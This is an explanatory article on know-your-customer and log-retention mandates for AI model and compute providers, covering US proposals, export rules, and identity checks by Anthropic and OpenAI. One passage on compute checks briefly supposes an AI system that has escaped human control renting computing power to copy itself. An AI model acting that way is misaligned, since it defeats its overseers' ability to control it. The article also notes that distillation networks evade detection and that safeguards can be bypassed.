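# Know-your-customer and log-retention mandates for AI providers and their unintended effects

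## What the mandates ask for and where the idea comes from

Know-your-customer and log-retention mandates require companies that sell AI models, or the computing power behind them, to check who their customers are and keep records of what those customers do. Some of these mandates are already law, and many more are proposals. Some companies also run checks that the law doesn't require. Proponents took the idea from the older practice of banks checking account holders' identities and from older laws that make telephone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications.

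### One request and the companies behind it

Suppose a woman pastes her employment contract into a legal-advice app and asks whether the notice period is normal. The company behind the app is a reseller, which means it buys access to another firm's AI model and sells that access to its own customers. It forwards her question to a model provider, a firm that offers an AI model through an app or a programming interface. The model provider runs the model on hardware from a compute provider, a firm that rents out chips and data centres.

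The reseller, here the app company, is closest to the woman and can record the most: her email address, her card payment, her phone's network address, the contract and the answer. The model provider also handles the contract and the answer, and can store both along with the time of the request and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and by which providers bill). But its account holder is the app company, not the woman. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four large suppliers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four identify the account behind a request and can trace requests back to it, which Ansari distinguishes from a full regulatory check of the customer. In this example the trace stops at the app company, and the model provider receives the woman's name only because it appears at the top of her contract.

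The compute provider knows the model provider as a customer and normally knows nothing about the woman. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that compute providers have billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware runs. It considers this probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running one to answer users, and to estimate how much computing a customer has used. To find out what data went into the training, the provider would need direct access to the customer's code and files.

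The estimate is simple arithmetic and does not require reading any prompts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in actual use, the number of seconds it ran and the number of chips. A thousand chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second each, running at 40 per cent of peak for 30 days, perform about $10^{24}$ operations. That is a tenth of the training total above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

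In some real chains, the AI company owns its data centres, so the model provider and the compute provider are the same firm. When someone rents chips to run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, there is no model provider, and only the compute provider can check anything. Other chains are deliberately long. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from US security agencies, describes third-party aggregators that automatically hide data about their users, so that the model provider cannot tell where a request began.

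### The check and the log

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a provider to establish and verify who a customer is, and often why they want the service, before or while serving them. A retention mandate is a law that makes providers keep specified records for a set time, whether or not anyone is under suspicion.

Identity checks and log retention can exist without each other. OpenAI, for example, offers zero data retention, which means it does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. The company can know exactly who such a customer is and still hold no copy of what they asked. Conversely, a service can store every conversation from an account opened with a throwaway email address. Legal requirements can separate the two as well. According to *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), providers of such systems must retain automatically generated logs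 so that investigators can trace what happened after an incident. The other records it lists concern model versions, datasets and deletion policies, not customers' identity documents.

Some proposals combine identity checks with logging, because a log alone may trace suspicious requests only to a throwaway address, while an identity check alone gives investigators a list of customers without showing which of them made the requests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large compute providers verify each customer's identity, record the intended AI project, and log all access and usage under that identity. Providers would refuse unverified customers any computing above a set threshold.

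Linking conversations to verified identities also causes most of the intrusion. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, points out that people use AI as a therapist or a close friend, and that tying those conversations to a verified identity could harm their privacy in many ways. It adds that such conversations hardly need a model with dangerous capabilities, which is an argument for requiring identity checks only for access to those capabilities.

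### Subscriber data, metadata and content

The law sorts these records by what they reveal. Subscriber data identify who holds an account. For an AI service, these are the name and payment card behind a paid subscription. Metadata record details of a use of the service other than what the user said, such as the fact that an account sent a request of 4,000 tokens from a certain network address at 02:14. Content data are the prompts, uploaded files and outputs, such as the employment contract and the model's reply to it.

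This division is older than chatbots. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime has the same three categories and calls metadata "traffic data". Cross-Border Data Forum's *Chart UN Cybercrime Convention Budapest Convention and Second Additional Protocol* (2025) reproduces the convention's definition of traffic data, which covers a communication's origin, destination, route, time, size, duration and type of service. A draft of the United Nations cybercrime convention also has the three categories.

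Content gets the strongest protection. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty limits the interception of content to a range of serious offences. Governments could not agree about metadata. Some considered the live collection of traffic data as intrusive as the interception of content, and the treaty lets them restrict it to the same degree. Many others considered it less intrusive, because traffic data alone do not disclose what anyone said.

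### Retaining, preserving and handing over

A retention mandate applies in advance to every customer it covers. A preservation order, or quick freeze, comes later and is much narrower. An authority orders a company not to delete particular records it already has. Under the Convention on Cybercrime, the order can last up to 90 days, and a state may allow renewal. To read the records, the police need a further power, typically a production order, which compels the company to hand over specified data. According to the Council of Europe report, production orders are for individual cases and do not authorise the police to collect subscriber records indiscriminately for data mining.

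The law treats retention, preservation and access differently because they affect different people. Retention affects everyone who uses the service, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Preservation affects the people and events in one investigation. Access is when the state learns what the records contain.

Preservation and access reach only records that still exist. If a model provider deletes its logs after 30 days and the police connect an account to a ransomware attack after six weeks, a preservation order comes too late to save them. The treaty drafters' report lists the reasons why records may be missing: the company never collected them, privacy law required it to delete them, or customers paid a flat rate and the company had no business reason to record their use. The drafters discussed requiring providers to collect and retain traffic data routinely, but left this out because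 they could not agree. They also imposed no identity check. Their report says that a provider need not register the users of prepaid phone cards, verify its subscribers' identities or resist the use of pseudonyms. KYC and retention mandates are meant to fill these two gaps.

The report also covers communications that pass through several companies. It says that often no single provider holds enough traffic data to find the source, because each has only part of it. A provider that receives a preservation order must therefore quickly disclose enough data to identify the other providers on the path, so that investigators can go to the next one. With an AI service, the path would run from the model provider to the reseller and then to the user, and investigators couldn't follow it past a reseller that keeps no records.

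### Two ancestors: banks and telephone companies

Banks check their customers to keep criminals from laundering money and financing terrorism. The international standard, set by an intergovernmental body called the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), rules out anonymous accounts. A bank must make its checks when a customer relationship begins, when someone makes a single transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, when it suspects a crime, and when it doubts the identity data it already has. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Combating Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, the bank first identifies the customer and verifies the identity against reliable documents from an independent source. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls it. FATF then requires the bank to find out what the account is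 for and to keep scrutinising transactions for as long as the relationship lasts. *Recommendation 10*, as published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart (CFATF), extends the checks to existing customers according to risk. Banks keep the files for at least five years, according to Persona (2023), a company that sells identity checks. The bank pays for the checks and recovers what it can from its customers.

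Telecom data retention helps investigators reconstruct, after a crime, who contacted whom and from where. The law requires operators to store metadata on all their subscribers for a fixed period. Operators keep the records without studying them until they expire or an authority with the legal power to do so requests some of them. The European Union made this compulsory with its Data Retention Directive of 2006, which the EU Court of Justice struck down in 2014. Some governments have reimbursed operators for the expense, while others have left them to absorb it.

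So a bank has to form a judgement about its customer, while a telephone company only has to store records. Heim and colleagues cite both as precedents for AI, along with airlines, which verify passengers and keep records on them. They make the same distinction, writing that verification requires active processing by the compute provider and record keeping does not.

The bank comparison fits some AI companies better than others. A bank can see the transfers it has to judge, and a model provider is in a roughly similar position because it can see prompts. A compute provider can see how heavily its chips are being used, but has to infer or ask what customers are using them for.

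### What supporters want to prevent

The case for identity checks is easiest to see with cyberattacks. BlueDot Impact gives the example of a genuine security firm that uses AI to find vulnerabilities at a bank so that they can be fixed. An AI company should not give the same help to an unknown entity in North Korea. The two requests may be identical, so a filter that reads only the text cannot tell them apart, but an identity check might. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons, since a vaccine laboratory and a would-be poisoner may both ask about a pathogen. BlueDot suggests verifying users of such capabilities, asking them for evidence of responsible use, watching their inputs and outputs for suspicious patterns, and reporting the worst cases to law enforcement. These measures could be temporary, lasting until society has adapted to the capability.

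US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The US export-control agency, BIS (2026), gave this as the reason for a new rule on remote access in November. Whether the rule applies depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so someone has to identify the customer. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had argued earlier, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, that control over rented computing can be more precise than control over chip sales. A government can set the permitted quantity, and the provider can suspend access at any time, which is impossible once a chip has been shipped.

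A newer concern is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's better model. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through distillation since at least late 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes proxy services that sell access through networks of fraudulent accounts and spread the traffic across them. When Anthropic released a new model during one such campaign, the company running the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many of these requests could individually pass for ordinary use, so detecting a campaign involves connecting the accounts, which requires logs. Campaigns are also harder to run if each account must belong to a different real person.

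Fighting fraud is the most ordinary aim, and companies pursue it even without a law requiring them to. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it might ask a small group of users with flagged accounts for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) lists investigating fraud and security problems among the company's reasons.

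Supporters also want the records for use after something goes wrong. Heim and colleagues argue that information about developers and their activities is critical for assigning liability. They think the law should require it because a developer who is breaking the law may not keep adequate records on its own.

These aims do not all need the same data. Enforcing an export control requires knowing who owns the customer and how much computing it used, but not its prompts. Catching someone who is designing a pathogen probably requires the content of their requests, because the time and length of a request reveal almost nothing about its subject. Distillation falls in between, because much of the evidence is in request volumes, timing and shared payment details. A single mandate that covered every aim would have to require all of this data, so it makes sense to ask which harm a proposal is meant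 to address.

A customer could stay under a limit on computing use at each of several cloud providers and still exceed it in total, which no single provider's records would show. For this reason, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that audits of computing use would probably need a platform on which providers share information.

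## Verifying who rents large amounts of computing power

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to check any customer who rents enough computing power to train one of the most capable models of the day. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a much broader requirement that American cloud companies check the identity of every foreign customer. The department later turned to export controls on chips, and the customer checks that took effect in November 2026 are part of those controls.

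### How much computing is a lot?

Egan and Heim define the threshold as a total number of arithmetic operations. They proposed starting at roughly the number used to train GPT-4, which they thought would cover only a handful of models. US policymakers soon settled on $10^{26}$ operations. President Biden used that threshold in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and California's legislature used it in a bill the following year.

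Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, so they need to convert. Suppose a chip delivers $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, which is about what an Nvidia H100 manages at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Then

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{11}\ \text{chip-seconds} \approx 69\ \text{million chip-hours}.$$

A customer who wants to finish in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, needs about 32,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $140 million.

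Customers do not rent that much computing power by accident. Egan and Heim point out that such a customer normally has to negotiate with a sales team and wants the chips connected in one large cluster. They expect nearly all customers to be far below the threshold and a few developers to be well above it. A university lab that runs 64 chips continuously for a year uses about 560,000 chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of the total above.

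Chip-hours are a crude measure, though, because they include failed experiments and test runs. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total computing can be two to four times that of the final training run, so a customer could use $10^{26}$ operations and end up with a model that took only a quarter of that to train. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. By their figures, the computing that goes into leading models doubles every six to 12 months, so the threshold covers more developers each year. But better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computing and stay under it. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly and say it might need to go up or down.

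A developer that owns its chips has no compute provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might have to monitor their own use and keep the same records, but they leave the details to further research.

### What the provider would do

The provider would first collect the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would then identify the company's key staff and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least a 25 per cent stake. For each of them it would collect a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, and check these against official registries. Egan and Heim think this part is easy, because a customer of this size has already given its bank the same information. They also see a benefit with no equivalent in banking, since an AI system that had escaped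 human control and was trying to rent computing power to copy itself would have to pass as a legitimate legal entity.

Finding out what the customer wants the chips for is much harder. The customer would describe its project in general terms and name anyone to whom it planned to sublet the computing, but the provider has few ways to confirm the description. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents even the provider from seeing the customer's data.

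Egan and Heim propose monitoring customers without reading their code, using what the provider already knows: the type of chip, how the chips are networked and how many hours they have run. They suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which would come on days 45 and 72 in the example above. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without having passed the identity check. It would also question customers that used far more computing than their stated project needed, or that appeared to be training a new model after saying they were only running a finished one.

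The government would write profiles of high-risk customers, and providers would report anyone who matched. Some of the signs that Egan and Heim list are strong, such as a place on a US sanctions list or money from an unexplained source. Others, such as internet traffic from a "country of concern" or a senior manager with a post at one of its research institutes, are weak because they would also turn up at plenty of ordinary companies with international staff.

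The proposed restrictions on service would cover fewer customers than the reporting requirement. Egan and Heim recommend requiring providers to get a licence before supplying above-threshold computing to companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. They oppose a ban on all Chinese customers, arguing that it would cost American cloud companies business and encourage China to build its own capacity.

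Egan and Heim are less sure how a regulator would catch a provider that skips the checks, since the provider knows far more about its business than the regulator does. In banking, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim recommend meaningful fines, rewards for whistleblowers and spot checks on customers. Spot checks look more practical for computing providers than for banks, because so few customers would be above the threshold.

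### Heavy use of finished models

Egan and Heim's scheme covers building models and excludes inference, which is the running of a finished model. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly $2\times10^{11}$ operations to produce one, so the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would produce about 500 trillion tokens. A criminal group that generated a billion tokens of malware and phishing messages would use two millionths of the threshold, or about 140 chip-hours at the chip speed assumed above. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, so the real figure might be several times higher, but a handful of rented chips and a downloaded open-weight model would still be enough.

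A threshold low enough to catch this group would also cover almost every business that rents an AI chip. Egan and Heim face the same difficulty with small specialised models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They decide against covering these models because providers would collect more information than anyone could use, and the burden on industry would be heavy. They would leave those risks to other safeguards.

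A threshold on total chip-hours would catch some heavy inference, but compute providers would mostly end up verifying well-known companies rather than the people typing the prompts. For example, a company that serves a chatbot to millions of people may well use $10^{26}$ operations in doing so.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Department of Commerce wrote its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) to carry out two presidential orders with different aims. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the AI order of October 2023, added a duty to report foreigners who train large models.

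The identity check applied to rentals of any size, because a hacker needs only a cheap server. It covered every US company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice, and it included free trials. A Portuguese student renting a small virtual server for a few dollars a month would have had to prove her identity. She could have used an ordinary chatbot without a check under this rule, because chatbot users don't rent a machine on which they can install software.

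Each company would have written a customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have collected the customer's name, address, email, telephone number and source of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also have collected the names of beneficial owners, using the same 25 per cent test as Egan and Heim. It could have verified this information with documents or by other methods, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The programme would have had to specify when the company would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify the customer's identity.

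US persons, including permanent residents and anyone located in the country, were exempt. But companies couldn't avoid some checking of American customers, because they couldn't tell who was exempt without asking, and the Department of Commerce expected "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American.

Companies also had to record the network addresses from which a foreign customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access. This made the identity programme a small retention mandate as well. Companies had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, protect them with measures such as encryption, and limit which employees could see them.

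An American provider would have to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification programme, and give the department a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. Each year the provider would have to certify its own programme and those of its resellers to the department, and report how many foreign accounts it could not verify.

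Reporting on AI training was a separate, much narrower duty. A provider that knew a foreign person was using its service to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks had 15 days to tell the department. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the finished model against theft and any relevant security breaches in the past four years. The department left the exact technical threshold to later interpretive rules. If a model looked harmless when the contract was signed but the provider later had reason to think otherwise, the 15 days would start then.

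The Secretary of Commerce could also impose "special measures", which were bans or conditions on accounts, aimed either at a particular foreign person or at a country from which significant numbers of people used American cloud services for attacks. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary renewed it, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. Breaking the rules carried a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. A deliberate violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

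### The industry's objections

Trade associations for cloud and hosting companies objected in their public comments that the proposal covered too many ordinary services and that foreign customers would move to competitors abroad. Egan and Heim had already conceded that, under their own scheme, customers who cared most about privacy might leave for countries with lighter rules if the US acted alone, and that America's lead in computing could shrink. They replied that their threshold would affect very few customers, all large enough to afford the expense, and that the US could persuade other countries to adopt the same checks because it has influence over the supply of chips.

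The Department of Commerce could not use the first reply, since its identity check had no threshold. Instead, it offered to exempt a provider from identifying customers if the Secretary found that the provider had a good enough programme for detecting and stopping abuse. That would suit a large company that already employs a security team. A small hosting firm would have to write the programme, get senior management to approve it, apply to the Secretary and send in updates every year, which might well be more work than checking customers' identities. Commerce planned for a consortium to help small providers with tools and expertise.

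The exemption could also reduce customers' privacy by giving providers a reason to share more customer data with law enforcement. One factor in the Secretary's decision was whether a provider voluntarily gave law enforcement forensic information about attacks, though any such help had to be lawful.

Cost is a strong objection to checking every foreign account but a weak one to checking a few dozen very large customers. Egan and Heim suggested a light check for everyone and a thorough one above the threshold. The 2024 proposal came close to that structure, but its basic check was not especially light.

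### Two schemes that stalled

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. His own 2021 order remained in force, so the Commerce Department kept its authority over customer identification. In March 2025, 14 months after publication, the rule was still a proposal. When Commerce acted on rented computing in November 2026, it amended the export regulations and did not change the part of the federal code where the identification programme would have gone.

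California came closer to requiring such checks when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. One clause covered operators of large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what its business purpose was, and then assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep network addresses and access times, hold records of its checks for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to its general approach of regulating models by size and cost, and the cluster clause got little attention in the debate.

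The clause did not cover small customers, so it was closer to Egan and Heim's scheme than the Commerce proposal was. Unlike the Commerce proposal, it applied to both Americans and foreigners.

### Checks through export control

US export regulations have long included "Know Your Customer" guidance, a list of warning signs that should make a seller ask more questions before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added a warning sign for cloud companies. A provider helping to train a very large model for a company based outside a short list of allied countries was to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, make sure that someone applied for a licence. To get chips under one of the rule's licence exemptions, buyers in the allied countries had to certify that they would not, without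 permission, rent them to companies based elsewhere for such training.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The same month it published guidance with new warning signs for chip sellers, including a data centre operator that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the chips it has ordered. It also warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a customer was training a model for Chinese military or intelligence use. The guidance did not set up an identification programme like the one from 2024.

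Customer checks also apply to chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires companies that manufacture and package chips for other firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this depends on who designed the chip. The rule is meant to stop a restricted company from ordering chips through a designer that looks harmless.

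Members of Congress wanted clearer authority over rented chips. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to the use of chips over the internet. In June, two House members who still called cloud access a loophole introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

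The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted under its existing powers. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. A data centre that takes on such a customer after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. The deadline for those already serving such customers is 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. The document also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

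Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the 32,000 chips in the earlier example. At the speed assumed there, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations.

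The new threshold measures the capacity a customer can use at one time, whereas Egan and Heim add up the operations over the life of a project. BIS wanted the rule to apply to running advanced models as well as training them, and a capacity threshold covers both. It still misses a criminal group with a handful of chips, and even the heaviest users if their owners are based in countries outside the rule.

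Operators can't avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing for Chinese-owned customers separate from the rest. They also say the rule makes some contestable claims about the legality of earlier arrangements with such customers. The details may change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

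Most of this requires a provider to know who owns its customer, which is the easier half of Egan and Heim's scheme. One exception also requires the harder half, which is knowing what the customer is doing with the chips. BIS does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops use to suggest products. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia to recommend shoes, but the data centre needs a licence if the retailer trains a language model on them.

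## Verifying who uses an AI model

A company that rents out thousands of chips at a time has few customers, and its sales staff have probably met most of them. The provider of a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users and may know little more about them than an email address. Ansari adds that requests to a model are small, very numerous and often generated by other software. A model provider can't check an identity for every request, so it checks the account and assumes that its owner is still the one using it.

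No general US law requires AI model providers to verify who uses their models, though OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily verify some users. China requires users to give their real names, while American legislators have paid more attention to users' ages.

### An identity check, step by step

Anthropic relaxes some of the refusals of its model, Claude, for security researchers who prove their identity. For example, a freelance programmer who finds a flaw in an open-source program might apply after Claude refuses to help her show that an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic also requires some users to identify themselves when they haven't applied for anything. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may see a verification prompt when opening certain capabilities, during routine checks of the platform, or for other safety and legal reasons.

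The programmer needs a phone with a camera and a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital licences, presumably because they are easier to doctor. Her pictures go to Persona, the company Anthropic hired to check identities.

Software for this kind of check reads the text on the document, compares the layout with the official design and looks for signs of editing. The coded lines at the bottom of a passport's photo page contain check digits, which the issuing office calculates from the passport number, birth date and expiry date. Wrong check digits can expose a careless forgery, but a competent forger can calculate the right ones.

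Persona may then ask for a live selfie. Face-matching software converts the selfie and the passport photo into lists of numbers, called templates, and measures how similar the templates are. Someone has to choose the minimum similarity score that counts as a match. A higher minimum lets fewer impostors through but turns away more people who have aged since their passport photo was taken.

If a user passes the identity check, Anthropic knows that someone who looks like the photo was holding a document that looked genuine, but it has learned nothing about what the user will do with a working exploit.

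An applicant who fails Anthropic's check can try again several times. Anthropic says that better lighting or a different document solves most problems, and if those don't work, the applicant can fill in a form to have staff review the case. OpenAI is less flexible. According to its *API Organization Verification*, nobody can manually override a result or give further details about it, though some customers get a retry or an appeal. In a forum post titled *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an OpenAI account in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked him out before he could try his passport. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but software can easily make this mistake, and applicants have difficulty getting it corrected.

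A check can collect an image of the user's ID and the information on it, a photo or video of the user, a facial template, and the result of the check, according to the Anthropic policy quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Persona stores the ID and selfie, and Anthropic decides how long it keeps the data. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's system, for example to decide an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train models on them. Both companies may have to disclose the records in response to a valid legal demand, and the records are also a target for thieves.

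### Whom the companies check

Anthropic's privacy policy has covered identity checks since 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the change applies to consumer plans and not to businesses or developers, who have separate terms. SC Media reported that the few users whose accounts are flagged can use the check to appeal instead of losing the account outright. The checks predate the change. In April, Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quoted the company as limiting them to a few cases of apparent fraud or abuse.

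For a wrongly flagged user, an identity check is better than a ban, but it still requires handing over a passport because a detection system made a mistake. Some users object to Persona in particular because of its data retention policies and because the investor Peter Thiel has stakes in both companies.

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025, when it made some advanced models and features available only to those that passed. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) described a check in which someone from the organisation presented a government identity document. OpenAI now distinguishes this from business verification, which covers the organisation's legal name, address, registration or tax number and intended use of the models. Depending on the product, OpenAI requires one check or both. Advertisers, for example, need only the business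 check.

Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which hinders the distillation networks described earlier. An organisation that fails verification keeps its existing access. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for government identification to confirm their eligibility for its services, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions.

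### Stronger tools for verified defenders

Both companies now let verified security professionals do things with their models that the public can't. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues, as BlueDot Impact does, that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI wants to give defenders the stronger tools first, and prefers "strong KYC and identity verification" to having its staff decide case by case who should get them.

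Many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work such as analysing malware or checking a patch. Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity, and is for authorised break-in tests and writing exploits.

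An individual who passes the identity check for Blue gains almost no extra help with the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for the public and 2.0 per cent for Blue users, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in Red, completed 95.0 per cent. A higher compliance rate does not necessarily mean greater skill, and on one hard test of exploit writing the general model did better under the standard conditions.

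Individuals can normally apply only for the Blue tier. They need a paid account and a physical security key for signing in, and must then complete an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that this includes a government ID check and a KYC check. The security key is meant to stop criminals from getting around the identity check by stealing a verified account. Passing the check does not guarantee approval. On newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI reserves the Red tier for organisations, which go through a separate review. It bars users in both tiers from passing their access on to customers.

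Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. Defense Access is open to individuals, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

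For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence of the applicant's work as well as its identity. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and provide a recent contract, test report or client reference with the confidential parts removed. These checks resemble a bank's questions about the purpose of an account much more than a passport scan does. A criminal group could set up a company that met these conditions, but it would have to wait a year and find two qualified people willing to be named as its testers.

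Users give up some privacy for this access. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone enrolled except organisations that already have an exemption, and OpenAI does not include zero data retention by default. As a result, the people most likely to handle secret vulnerabilities usually have both a verified identity and a stored log. The log has a sensible purpose, because an identity check cannot stop a qualified tester from attacking a system without permission, and the provider needs some way to notice.

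OpenAI also found a technical fault in its own verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised and invited users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

### How a small error rate affects 100 million users

Take a service with 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. If an identity check wrongly refuses 1 per cent of honest people, it turns away

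$$0.01 \times 99{,}999{,}000 \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

of them. Suppose it also stops 900 of the 1,000 malicious users. That is very generous, because plenty of criminals have valid passports. Even so, only about one in 1,100 of the people it refuses is malicious.

An error rate of 1 per cent may be too optimistic as well. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, the best face-matching software fails on well under 1 per cent of pairs of good-quality photographs of the same person. But people at home have scratched licences and bad lighting. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) used 3,991 participants to test five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document. One product that performed evenly across demographic groups still rejected about 10.5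 per cent of genuine users (plus or minus 4.5 points). Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

At 10.5 per cent, the service would turn away over ten million honest people on their first attempt. If nine out of ten of them got through by retrying, about a million would still be locked out.

Now suppose the service checks only people who want help writing exploits. The 100,000 applicants include 500 of the malicious users. With the original error rates, the check refuses 995 honest people and 450 malicious ones, so nearly a third of its refusals are correct. With the 10.5 per cent rate, it refuses about 10,400 honest people, a thousandth of the earlier figure.

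The result improved because the check covers far fewer honest people, and one applicant in 200 is malicious rather than one user in 100,000. A mistake also does less harm, because a rejected applicant can still use the ordinary model to fix code or write a letter.

The other 500 malicious users never apply and keep using the ordinary model. Limiting identity checks to the riskiest capabilities therefore works only if the ordinary model reliably withholds those capabilities. A user who can get the ordinary model to write the exploit anyway doesn't need to pass an identity check.

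Anthropic's checks on flagged accounts have a similar advantage if the flags are accurate. A system that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest users would still require about 100,000 of them to prove their identity.

### Real names in China

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required users of many online services, including messaging and publishing, to provide real identity information. In January 2023, new rules extended this requirement to "deep synthesis" software, which generates text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users through a mobile number, an identity card number, a company registration code or the state's digital identity service, and may not let unverified users publish.

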